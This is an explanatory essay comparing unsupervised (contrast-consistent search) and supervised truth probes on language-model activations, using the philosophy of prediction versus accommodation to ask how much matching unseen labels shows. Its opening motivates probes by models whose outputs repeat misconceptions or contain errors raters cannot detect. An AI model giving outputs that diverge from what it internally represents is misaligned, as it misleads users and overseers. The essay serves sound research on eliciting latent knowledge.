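# Unsupervised and supervised truth probes: whether matching unseen labels counts for more than fitting them

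## The two probes and the question they raise

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build these probes because a model's output can be a poor guide to what its activations contain. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this can happen. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. If the activations still contain information about what is true, a probe might recover it.

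A truth probe can be supervised or unsupervised. To make a supervised probe, people label statements as true or false and fit a classifier to those labels. An unsupervised probe is built from the model's activations alone, and labels are used only afterwards, to measure its accuracy. The best-known unsupervised method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced by Burns and colleagues.

Suppose a supervised and an unsupervised probe both agree with human labels. Only the supervised probe had labels to work from, so the unsupervised probe may seem to deserve extra credit, much as people trust a forecast more than an explanation after the event. Whether it does is a special case of an old dispute about prediction in science, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces to the nineteenth century. Applying that dispute to probes requires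 knowing fairly precisely how each probe uses its data.

### Activations, linear probes and held-out labels

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has its own list of numbers, often thousands of them. Burns and colleagues usually take the last token's list from the last layer. This list is a vector, so it defines a point in a space with one dimension per number, and texts that the model processes differently correspond to different points.

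A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector φ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant b. This gives the score θ·φ + b, where θ is the list of weights. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the text is true. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 3 becomes about 0.95 and a score of −3 becomes about 0.05. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which is why people in this field talk about "truth directions". Linear probes are deliberately weak, so when one succeeds, the model's activations must already largely separate the two groups of texts.

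Researchers test whether a probe has learned anything general by fitting it on a training set and scoring it on a separate test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. It is meant to catch overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental patterns in its training sample and then does worse on new examples. Held-out labels are labels that influenced neither the fitting nor the choice of a probe.

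### Contrast-consistent search on one question

CCS begins by answering a yes-or-no question both ways. For "Are cats mammals?", an example from Burns and colleagues, this gives the contrast pair "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two texts is true, but nobody needs to know which to write them. The language model processes each text separately, producing an activation vector φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text.

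These two vectors differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one text is true while the other is false. Only the difference in truth is of any interest, but the difference in wording is likely to be the larger, and it would ruin the search: a probe that merely detected the word "Yes" would give confident and opposite verdicts on every pair. CCS therefore computes the average of all the "Yes" vectors in the training set, μ⁺, and the average of all the "No" vectors, μ⁻, and subtracts each average from its own group:

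φ̃⁺ = φ⁺ − μ⁺ and φ̃⁻ = φ⁻ − μ⁻

An invented example with a single number per text shows the effect. Say the "Yes" texts average 5 and the "No" texts average −5, and the cat question gives 5.8 and −5.7. After the subtraction it gives 0.8 and −0.7. A question whose right answer is "No", such as "Are snakes mammals?", might start at 4.3 and −4.4 and end at −0.7 and 0.6. Before the subtraction every "Yes" text was positive. Afterwards the true texts are positive and the false ones negative. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the removed component as the syntactic difference between the halves, the most salient feature of the pair. What remains is whatever varies from question to question, and in the invented example that happens to be truth. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the vectors, but they report that this matters less.)

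Next, one linear map with a sigmoid turns each vector into a probability. The same weights and the same constant serve both halves, but p⁺ comes from the "Yes" vector and p⁻ from the "No" vector:

p⁺ = σ(θ·φ̃⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ·φ̃⁻ + b)

Here p⁺ is the probability that "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true, and p⁻ is the probability that the "No" version is true. The weights start out random, so the probabilities are meaningless at first. CCS adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the probe violates two requirements.

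The consistency loss is (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))². It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own this requirement has a lazy solution, since a probe that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies it perfectly. So CCS adds a confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The confidence loss also has a lazy solution of its own, a probe that calls everything false. It takes both losses to rule out both evasions, as some invented verdicts on the cat question make plain:

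| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged verdict for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The last column shows CCS's final answer. Both p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ should be the probability that the answer is "Yes", but training only encourages them to be equal. CCS takes their average, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), and answers "Yes" if it exceeds 0.5.

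The total loss is the mean over all contrast pairs in the training set. Burns and colleagues start from a random direction, adjust the weights over 1,000 passes through the data, repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. None of these steps uses labels. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) describes the result geometrically. The weight vector is perpendicular to a flat boundary that separates statements from their negations, and its length affects only how confident the probe is.

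The top and bottom rows of the table have the same loss and opposite verdicts. CCS can find a line along which true and false statements separate, but its loss doesn't determine which end is "true". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) calls this sign ambiguity.

### Logistic regression on the same activations

The supervised probe in this comparison is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Burns and colleagues give it the same contrast pairs with the same averages subtracted. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) explains that the probe receives the two vectors of a pair joined end to end, so it has a separate weight for every number in each vector. It too ends in a sigmoid and returns a probability that the answer is "Yes".

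The two probes differ in their loss. For each training question, the logistic regression loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled answer. If it puts "Yes" at 0.85 on the cat question and the label is "Yes", the loss is about 0.16. If the label were "No", the loss would be about 1.90, and fitting would push the weights the other way. CCS doesn't use labels, so its loss for the pair of probabilities behind a verdict of 0.85 is 0.05 in both cases. Changing every label in the training set would therefore change the direction that logistic regression returns but not the one that CCS returns.

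### The experiment of 2022

Burns and colleagues ran both methods on six language models: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. They used ten public datasets covering sentiment and topic classification, inference between sentences, story completion, question answering and physical common sense, and turned each into questions with two possible answers. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, except one that had only 500, and balanced the two labels so that guessing would score 50%. They used 60% of the examples for training and 40% for testing, and phrased each dataset's questions in 8 to 13 ways.

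As a baseline they simply asked the model. In zero-shot prompting the model receives the question without worked examples, and the answer to which it assigns the higher probability counts as its reply. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question, so a calibrated version shifts the threshold until half the replies fall on each side. The accuracies, in per cent, were these:

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
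|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1 | 68.6 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 76.8 | 62.8 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the examples in the test sets. That is a fair reason, but the omission helps CCS. On T0, calibrated prompting reached 90.5% and CCS 77.6%. Including T0 in the average would shrink CCS's lead over calibrated prompting from 4 points to a little over 1.

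CCS drew attention because it could beat the model's own answers without using labels. It did so on four of the five models and lost by about two points on RoBERTa. It also varied less when the wording of the question changed. But logistic regression beat CCS on every model, by margins from under 8 points on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA to almost 18 on RoBERTa. Burns and colleagues treat logistic regression as a ceiling because it uses labelled data. This is only a convention, since an unsupervised probe could in principle do better on the test questions than a supervised probe that learned from only a few hundred labels.

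All of these models are old by now, but researchers still use the design. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues build the same contrast pairs on Llama 3.1, subtract the same averages, and again compare CCS with a supervised probe, which they call a ceiling. They found no technique that performed reliably on datasets they had made harder in ways meant to resemble real use, whether it worked without labels or used labels from an easier task.

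### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers describe the contrast between matching labels and fitting them as one between prediction and accommodation. Barnes introduces it in *The Paradox of Predictivism* with an example of two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why certain investments rose and fell over the past five years, but one gave his account before the five years began and the other gave hers after they ended. Many people would hire the first adviser, and anyone who thinks this preference is reasonable is leaning towards predictivism, the view that evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it.

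Whether a hypothesis predicts data or accommodates them depends on whether the data were used to make it, not on when they became known, although the example of the advisers may suggest otherwise. Early writers on the subject did think timing mattered, and Karl Popper counted a result as a prediction only if nobody yet knew it when the theory appeared. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, explains why most philosophers have given up this view. Astronomers had known about the slow drift in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein published general relativity. Yet Einstein is usually said to have predicted the drift, because it seems to have played no role in the construction of his theory. Dellsén therefore says that a hypothesis accommodates data if it fits them and its author designed it to fit them, and predicts data if it fits them without being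 designed to. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, similarly say that a theory's novel predictions concern observations "not used in its formulation".

None of these philosophers writes about probes, so this extends their definitions to a new case. The hypothesis is that a particular direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, and the data are the human labels. Dellsén prefers to say that a hypothesis "fits" its data, where others say that it entails them, because many hypotheses are statistical. That word suits probes, which are right 71% or 84% of the time and never entail a label. "Designed to fit" has to cover choosing a probe as well as building one, because someone who tries several probes and keeps the one that agrees best with certain labels has used those labels, even if no weight was fitted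 to them. Agreement with data used to build or choose the probe is accommodation, and agreement with any other data is prediction.

On the timing definition, CCS would have predicted nothing in 2022, because the labels in the experiment's film-review dataset had been public since 2011. On the definition by use, the age of the labels is irrelevant, and only whether the procedure used them matters. When a logistic regression probe agrees with the 60% of labels it was fitted to, it therefore accommodates them, but when it agrees with the other 40%, it predicts them, just as CCS does. "Supervised" describes how a probe was made, so the same supervised probe can accommodate one set of labels and predict another.

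A well-known problem with the definition by use, as Barnes points out, is that it makes a theory's standing depend on what its author knew and intended, which scientists weighing the theory can seldom find out. This is less of a problem for probes, because the code that fitted a probe shows exactly which labels were used to fit it. But the code is much less likely to show which other probes the researchers tried and dropped.

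### Three comparisons

People often say something like "CCS matches labels it never saw, whereas a supervised probe merely fits them". That sentence can refer to three different comparisons, and whether matching unseen labels counts for more than fitting them depends on which one the speaker means.

Taken literally, the question compares how well CCS matches unseen labels with how well logistic regression matches its own training labels. But a large enough probe can match its training labels whatever they are. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports supervised probes that fit their training data exactly, with 400 training examples in spaces of 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. As in a system of simultaneous equations, each example imposes one condition and each weight is an unknown. With more unknowns than conditions, there is normally a solution for any set of labels, even ones assigned by coin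 toss.

In their 2022 experiment, Burns and colleagues scored both probes on the same held-out 40% of each dataset, so the 83.7% for logistic regression and the 71.2% for CCS are both test scores. Neither probe was trained on the test labels. Anyone who cites these figures as a comparison of prediction with fitting has misread the table.

Researchers can also test both probes on a new kind of question, for example by training them on film reviews and testing them on physical common sense. Held-out film reviews still resemble the training reviews, so a probe can do well on them by using a regularity that holds only for film reviews. Testing on a new kind of question is the closest comparison to how people hope to use truth probes, which is on questions that humans cannot answer reliably. Such questions have no trustworthy labels for fitting or checking a probe.

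## Why a successful prediction might count for more than a fit

Nobody can check a probe directly on questions that lack trustworthy labels, so confidence in it has to come from its record on questions that have them. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about whether data support a hypothesis more strongly when they played no part in producing it. William Whewell thought they did, because a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill disagreed, writing in 1843 that fulfilled predictions are "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that it is strange for scientific thinkers to lay much stress on them (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

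Philosophers distinguish two versions of predictivism. Strong predictivism holds that prediction is better in itself than fitting. Weak predictivism holds that prediction is a sign of something else valuable, such as a reliable way of arriving at hypotheses. The difference matters for probes because, if a successful prediction is only a sign, it loses its value for anyone who can inspect what it is a sign of. Much about a probe can be inspected, including its code, its weights and its accuracy on held-out labels. Applying the philosophers' arguments to probes means extending them.

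### Ninety-nine coin tosses

The best-known modern argument comes from Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. He imagines someone who watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, recites the results and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. In a second case, someone writes down all 100 results before the tossing starts, again ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The people Maher asked put the probability of heads on the 100th toss at about 1/2 in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

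Let T be the full list of 100 results, E the 99 results observed so far, and O the statement that whoever proposed T had E to work with. Predictivism then amounts to an inequality:

P(T | E & ¬O) > P(T | E & O)

In words, T is more probable if its author got E right without having seen it. Maher derives this from the reliability of the method that produced T, which he defines as the probability that a hypothesis is true given that the method generated it. To keep the mathematics simple, he supposes that a method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. Write r for the probability, before any tosses, that the method is reliable, and q for the probability that a method no better than chance would have matched E. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the method is reliable after a match is

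r / (r + (1 − r)q)

The forecaster had to get 99 tosses right, so q is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Even someone who initially gave one chance in a trillion that anybody could foresee coin tosses should end up almost certain that this person can. The reciter would have matched E whatever it was, so q is 1 and the formula returns r, which means the match is no evidence about whether the reciter can foresee tosses. The philosopher Hudson describes a variant by Howson and Franklin (1991), in which the match confirms that the forecaster has reliable advance information about the tosses.

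Maher thinks chemists reasoned in this way about Mendeleyev's periodic table. The 1871 table contained 62 elements and some gaps, and Mendeleyev described three undiscovered elements that would fill them. Chemists were sceptical until two of the three, gallium and scandium, were discovered, and then they expected the third. Going from 62 elements to 64 adds little to the data, so Maher concludes that the successful predictions had impressed them. But Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, their survey of the debate, write that it remains unclear how far chemists were persuaded by the predictions and how far by the table's treatment of chemistry they already knew.

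### What counts as the method of a probe

For a probe, T is the hypothesis that a particular direction sorts statements into true and false, and E is a set of human labels. The method is the whole procedure that produced the direction, which is everything from writing the contrast pairs to minimising the loss for CCS, and fitting the labels for logistic regression.

A match between a probe and some labels could support three different claims:

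- **The direction claim:** these particular weights separate true statements from false ones, including statements that nobody has labelled yet.
- **The method claim:** the procedure tends to find such directions, so it should also work on other models and datasets.
- **The criterion claim:** truth is the feature that a demand for consistent and confident verdicts picks out.

The method claim can be true even if the criterion claim is false. If truth were so prominent in the activations that almost any search would find it, CCS would succeed very often, but its loss would explain little of that success.

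Maher's argument supports the method claim directly, and the direction claim only through the method claim. When a supervised probe has more weights than examples, q is close to 1 for its own training labels, so matching them provides almost no evidence. CCS was trained without labels, so its match with them does provide evidence about the procedure.

Two of Maher's assumptions fit the comparison between the probes badly, though. First, he assumes that if someone doesn't yet know which hypothesis a method has produced, learning that the method received E doesn't change how reliable it seems. This is reasonable for a fair coin, where seeing 99 results doesn't help predict the 100th, but wrong for probes. Anyone who hears that one procedure received 600 labelled examples and another received none should expect more of the one with labels, even before seeing any scores. Maher points out that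 predictivism can fail when this assumption does. Second, his inequality compares a method with itself, with and without access to the data, whereas CCS and logistic regression are different methods with different prospects from the start.

The assumption that a method is either reliable or random is also too simple. Maher later allowed for degrees of reliability, but that still leaves out the possibility that CCS reliably finds something other than truth that happens to agree with the labels on the questions tested. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss. So although a tiny q rules out luck, it doesn't establish the criterion claim.

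### Good aim and fudging

Whether a theory fits some data is a matter of logic, so the theory's history can't explain the fit. A probe's direction, for example, sorts a given set of activations the same way whoever found it. It is therefore a mistake to defend prediction, as people sometimes do, by saying that if a theory was built to fit the data, its construction explains the fit, and that otherwise only its truth can. We do need to explain how somebody found a direction that sorts the activations correctly when there were so many others they could have found.

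Roger White's 2003 account distinguishes two reasons why a theorist may have selected a theory that fits the data. She may have designed it to fit, or her way of selecting theories may be reliably aimed at the truth, as a good archer's shots are aimed at the target. The match is evidence of good aim if she didn't design the theory to fit, but not if she did, because the design then explains the match. On this view, fitting explains why logistic regression agrees with its training labels, but not why CCS agrees with the same labels, since CCS wasn't fitted to them.

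White regards his view as a strong form of predictivism. He thinks prediction would still carry weight for a scientist who had all the available evidence, because she would remain unsure how reliable her own principles and instruments were. Something similar is true of CCS. Anyone can read all of its code and still not know whether minimising its loss leads to truth in a particular language model, so a match with labels is informative even to someone who has read everything available. But logistic regression wasn't designed to fit the held-out labels either. By White's reasoning, when it matches them, that is also evidence that it was well aimed, and the training labels explain why it was.

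Peter Lipton argues that a successful prediction can count for more than a fit because someone who has to accommodate an awkward fact is tempted to fudge the theory until it fits. Chemists once believed that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When some substances were found to gain weight as they burned, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A critic can in principle see that this is contrived without knowing its history, but Lipton argues that scientists are poor judges of whether their own theories are contrived, so knowing that someone made a theory to fit is a useful warning.

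Researchers can easily test a probe on examples it wasn't fitted to, and if its weights were contrived to suit the training labels, accuracy will usually drop. That makes Lipton's warning less worrying for the weights than it might seem, even though nobody can tell by looking at several thousand of them whether they are contrived. The human decisions around a probe, such as which prompts and which layer to use, are harder to check, and they leave as much room for fudging with CCS as with logistic regression.

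### A pattern or a list

In 2001, Marc Lange changed the coin example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads without exception. The reciter's forecast for the 100th toss now looks about as good as the forecaster's, even though the reciter accommodated the results and the forecaster predicted them. Lange concludes that prediction wasn't what made the difference in Maher's version. There, the reciter's irregular list looked like what Nelson Goodman called an arbitrary conjunction, a string of claims in which support for one lends no support to the others, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." Correctly predicting 99 irregular results suggests that something connects them after all, but when the results alternate, the connection is obvious without a successful prediction.

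A supervised probe that has memorised its examples is an arbitrary conjunction in this sense, because the fact that it is right about cats gives us no reason to expect it to be right about snakes. Douglas and Magnus discuss a similar case from Paul Churchland, in which a neural network is trained to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If the network has too much internal structure, it can encode each training example separately, and it then makes mistakes on new ones. A simpler network can succeed only by finding a general pattern.

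If Lange is right, the value of a close fit depends on how much room the probe had to memorise, and the use of labels is at most a warning sign. A linear probe with 400 examples and over 2,000 weights had plenty of room. With 100,000 examples, the same probe would have very little, so a close fit would be good evidence of a pattern even though the probe had used every label. For either probe, good performance on held-out examples can show that its verdicts form a consistent pattern, which supports the direction claim but has no bearing on the criterion claim.

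In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), John Worrall argues that Lange's suggestion fails and that Maher's view is best understood as a less well formulated version of his own.

### The wavelength of sodium light

Worrall's account begins with theories that don't specify the value of some quantity. In the wave theory of light, light is a periodic disturbance in an elastic medium, but the theory doesn't specify the wavelength of any particular kind of light. Physicists can shine sodium light through two slits, measure the bright and dark fringes and calculate the wavelength from them. They then have a more specific theory, which is the wave theory plus a wavelength for sodium light.

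Worrall says that the fringes support the specific theory only conditionally. For someone who already has reason to accept the wave theory, they are good evidence that sodium light has this wavelength. They give someone who doubts the wave theory no reason to change their mind, because the theory could have fitted a different spacing with a different wavelength. If the specific theory then correctly predicts the result of another experiment, say with a single slit, that result unconditionally supports both the wavelength and the wave theory.

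In *Objectivity in confirmation*, Votsis (2013) states the view as two exact principles and notes that Worrall restricts it to deterministic theories, which entail their data. Like the definition of prediction, the account applies to probes only if we replace "entails" with "fits".

With that change, logistic regression closely resembles the sodium case. The core theory is that true and false statements separate along some direction in this layer of the model. It leaves the probe's weights and constant open, which are thousands of numbers, whereas the two-slit experiment had to settle only the wavelength. The training labels fix these numbers, just as the fringes fix the wavelength. If we already accept that such a direction exists, the training labels support the one the probe finds. On their own, they are not evidence that one exists, at least when the probe is flexible enough to fit any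 labels. The held-out labels correspond to the single-slit experiment. They weren't used to fix any of the numbers, so a match with them supports both this direction and the core theory.

CCS sets its weights from the activations, without labels, so every label is a new test, like the single-slit experiment. CCS also rests on a more ambitious theory, that a truth direction exists and that requiring consistency and confidence is enough to find it (the criterion claim). If CCS matches the labels, that gives some support to both claims. A supervised probe can't support both. Even if logistic regression scored 100% on held-out labels, that would bear on the criterion claim only by showing that there is a direction to find.

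In his later work, Worrall asks whether anyone *needed* the data to reach the hypothesis, not whether they used them. If CCS and logistic regression found the same direction, the labels would not have been needed to reach it. Oddly, even the training labels would then support that direction unconditionally, including for the researcher who had fitted the supervised probe to them.

### The grounds behind a guess

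John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary". He thought prediction gets credit that belongs to the reason someone normally has for proposing a hypothesis before looking at the data. If the data then agree, the hypothesis has both the reason and the data in its favour, whereas a hypothesis tailored to the data has only the data. If the hypothesis was a mere guess, Keynes saw no value in its having come first.

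CCS did start with a reason, which is that a probe that tracks truth should give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. Without any such reason, a program could draw directions at random and hit on one that agrees with 71% of the labels. Like CCS, it would have used no labels, but hardly anyone would expect much from the next direction it drew. Maher's formula gives the same result, since r is zero for a program that is known to draw at random. A procedure that doesn't use labels therefore deserves credit for matching them only if there was some prior chance that it finds truth.

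Keynes's remark leaves out the effect of a successful prediction on the reason for making it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnes holds that a successful prediction also confirms the background beliefs that led someone to make it, and that accommodation doesn't. For CCS, the background belief is roughly the criterion claim. The label-free match therefore adds support beyond the grounds that were there already, but it supports the theory behind the probe directly and the probe only indirectly.

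### Howson's urn

Some philosophers went further than Maher and held that a hypothesis gets no support at all from data it was built to fit. Ronald Giere argued that such data "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Howson (1990), in *Fitting your theory to the facts*, gave a simple counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Someone draws many tickets, replacing each one before the next draw, and proposes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as the share among the draws. If 600 out of 1,000 draws are black, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of error of around three percentage points. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was built to fit them.

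Howson also explained where Giere had gone wrong. If only 300 of the 1,000 draws had been black, they would have counted heavily against the hypothesis that the share is 60%, even though the person drawing would then have proposed 30% instead.

The urn example depends on a trusted background model in which the draws are independent, each has the same chance of being black, and only that chance is unknown. A well-specified supervised probe is in much the same position. In the easiest case, researchers already have good reason to believe that a certain direction separates true from false statements, and they need labels only to place the boundary. They fit that one number to 600 labels, which support it in the way the draws support the 60%. It would be strange to trust the boundary more if someone had guessed it without labels. The same holds in principle for a probe with more weights, as long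 as the examples greatly outnumber the weights, the two groups really do separate along a line, and the examples come from the same source as the statements to which the probe will later apply.

That last condition fails in the uses people care about most. If researchers fit a probe to easy questions and apply it to questions that humans can't answer, they are using a sample from one population to draw conclusions about another. CCS avoids half of this problem because it needs no labels, so researchers can run it on the hard questions themselves. But the labels used to check CCS still come from the easy questions, so its track record is also a sample from the wrong population.

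Howson also restated Keynes's point in terms of probabilities. Suppose hypothesis h′ predicts the data, while hypothesis h has a free parameter and fits the data only once someone has set the parameter to a₀. Even if h and h′ are equally probable at the outset, h with the parameter set to a₀ is less probable than h alone, because it also specifies the parameter's value. If h′ is more probable than this fitted version of h once the data are in, the difference in their prior probabilities can explain why. A fitted probe also starts with a low prior probability, since any particular set of weights was very improbable before the fitting. The reasoning behind CCS gave the CCS direction some prior support. But when the background model holds, this difference matters less with every additional label, just as another thousand draws from the urn would outweigh earlier beliefs about its contents.

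### Two researchers and two datasets

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, Syrjänen (2022) denies that prediction has any general advantage over accommodation. In one of his examples, there are two independently collected datasets of 200 points each. Researcher A fits a model to the first dataset and predicts the second reasonably well, while researcher B fits a model to both. The models are about equally simple, and both researchers use cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model to part of the data and scoring it on the rest. Syrjänen sees no compelling reason to prefer A's model, and thinks that if either is better, it is B's, because it draws on more data. In his view, the apparent value of prediction is often just the value of having more data, or of having data that someone else collected.

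He acknowledges exceptions. Hitchcock and Sober claim that prediction has an advantage as a guard against overfitting only when the person judging a model doesn't know what it contains or how its author chose it, and Syrjänen thinks that even then a large enough dataset can guard against overfitting too. Douglas and Magnus put more weight on prediction because scientists never have perfect information, and because the formal safeguards against overfitting rest on assumptions that may not hold. Syrjänen replies that cross-validation works under much wider conditions than the safeguard they had in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own, because accommodated data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated. Burns and colleagues used public labels, which would be hard to tamper with, but it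 would be easier to report datasets selectively.

Syrjänen's example supports using the supervised probe if the aim is to classify more statements like those already labelled. It would make little sense to withhold 600 good labels from training just to predict them later. The example doesn't show which probe to use when there are no labels, which is the situation CCS was designed for.

### When both probes have passed a held-out test

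Suppose both probes have matched held-out labels well. We can use Maher's formula to calculate how much difference this makes, with some invented figures. Say that before the test, people give logistic regression a 90% chance of finding a truth direction and CCS a 20% chance, and that a useless probe would match the held-out labels this well one time in a thousand. Logistic regression, the supervised probe, has enough weights to fit any training labels.

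| Match | Chance before (r) | Chance of a match if the probe is useless (q) | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, training labels | 90% | 1 | 90% |
| Logistic regression, held-out labels | 90% | 0.001 | 99.99% |
| CCS, held-out labels | 20% | 0.001 | 99.6% |

CCS gains almost 80 percentage points in credibility, and logistic regression gains 10. CCS therefore gets more credit if credit means a bigger change of opinion, but it ends up no more credible than logistic regression. Its gain is larger only because people doubted it more to begin with. Both probes predicted the held-out labels, so prediction can't account for the difference. The table also favors CCS by treating the two matches as equally good, although logistic regression scored clearly higher in 2022.

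In a more extreme case, the two probes would have the same weights and so would classify every statement the same way. Nobody who knew this could reasonably trust one more than the other. Hitchcock and Sober make the same point about two scientists who propose the same theory, one by predicting data and the other by accommodating them. Learning that CCS had also found the direction might well increase confidence in that direction, but the increase would apply equally to both probes.

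Once the supervised probe has passed the same test, the label-free probe has no advantage as evidence for the direction claim. Its success is still evidence for the method claim and, more weakly, for the criterion claim. That evidence is useful to someone who wants to run CCS where there are no labels, and so logistic regression can't be used. The strength of the evidence depends largely on q, the chance that a useless probe would have matched the labels equally well, and the figure of one in a thousand for q was made up.

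## How much a match with unseen labels shows

It is easy to calculate q, the chance that a useless probe would match the labels, if "useless" means no better than tossing a coin. Suppose researchers freeze a probe before they see any test labels. They fix its weights and also its sign, which settles which end of the direction counts as true. Then 100 labelled questions arrive, half with the answer "Yes" and half with the answer "No", and the probe matches 71 of the labels. A coin has a chance of 1/2 on each question, so the probability of exactly k matches out of n is

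P(k) = C(n, k) × (1/2)ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of n. Scores above 71 would have been at least as impressive, so we add up the probabilities of all scores from 71 to 100. The total is about 0.000016, or one in 62,000.

This figure holds only under conditions that are easy to break. If the researchers had not fixed the probe's sign in advance, they could have reversed it to turn a score of 29 into 71, so the probability would double to 0.000032. That hardly matters here, but for a score of 55 the same change raises the probability from 18% to 37%. If they had tried many directions and kept the best, they would have to correct for that too. The 100 questions also have to be independent. If the 100 were really ten questions phrased ten ways each, the evidence would be closer to seven matches out of ten, and random guessing would match at least seven 17% of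 the time.

Ruling out coin-flipping is also a fairly weak result, since a score of 71 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 61% to 79%. With 400 test questions, the number Burns and colleagues had for most datasets, a score of 71% would narrow the range to between 66% and 75%, and the probability of scoring as well by flipping a coin would fall below one in 10¹⁶.

### Fitting labels assigned by coin toss

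The corresponding figure for a supervised probe and its own training labels can be as high as 1. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact number of ways in which a linear classifier can label a set of points. Say there are N points in general position, which means that they have no special alignments, such as three points in a plane lying on one line. If the classifier has d adjustable numbers, counting its constant, it can produce

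2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of the 2ᴺ possible labellings. A straight line in a plane has three adjustable numbers. For three points the formula gives 8, which is every possible labelling. For four points it gives 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can produce are those that put opposite corners in the same group.

Whenever d is at least N, the formula gives all 2ᴺ labellings. The supervised probe of 2022, a logistic regression, easily met this condition. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023), a follow-up to the original experiment, reports that the activation vectors have 1,024 numbers in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J. The probe read two vectors at once, so it had 2,048 or 8,192 weights for at most 600 training labels per dataset, enough to fit even random labels perfectly.

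How fast this freedom disappears is less obvious. For a classifier with 50 adjustable numbers, Cover's formula gives these shares:

| Training examples | Share of all labellings that it can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 120 | about 3% |
| 200 | less than one in a trillion |

A perfect fit to 50 labels is therefore no evidence that the classifier has found anything, but a perfect fit to 200 labels would be far better evidence than 71 matches on a fresh test. Fit to training labels is worthless as evidence only when the probe has at least about as many adjustable numbers as training examples. This is true of most truth probes that read whole activation vectors, unless the researchers restrict them.

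### The same fresh labels for both probes

Once both probes are frozen, neither has any freedom left, and the calculation for 71 matches out of 100 applies to both of them unchanged. If a probe's true accuracy on this kind of question is a, the probability of k matches out of n is proportional to

aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The expression includes the score and the accuracy but not how the weights were found, so equal scores on the same fresh labels are equal evidence of accuracy. For example, a score of 71 is about 8,700 times as probable for a probe with a true accuracy of 70% as for a coin, whether the probe is CCS or logistic regression.

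The supervised probe's higher score is therefore better evidence of accuracy than the CCS probe's lower one. Suppose logistic regression matches 84 of the 100 labels, which is roughly its average in 2022. That score is more than 100 times as likely if the probe's true accuracy is 80% as it is if the true accuracy is 70%. A CCS score of 71, also close to its average, is about 10 times as likely at 70% as at 80%. Someone who prefers the CCS probe for this kind of question because it never used labels is probably choosing the less accurate probe.

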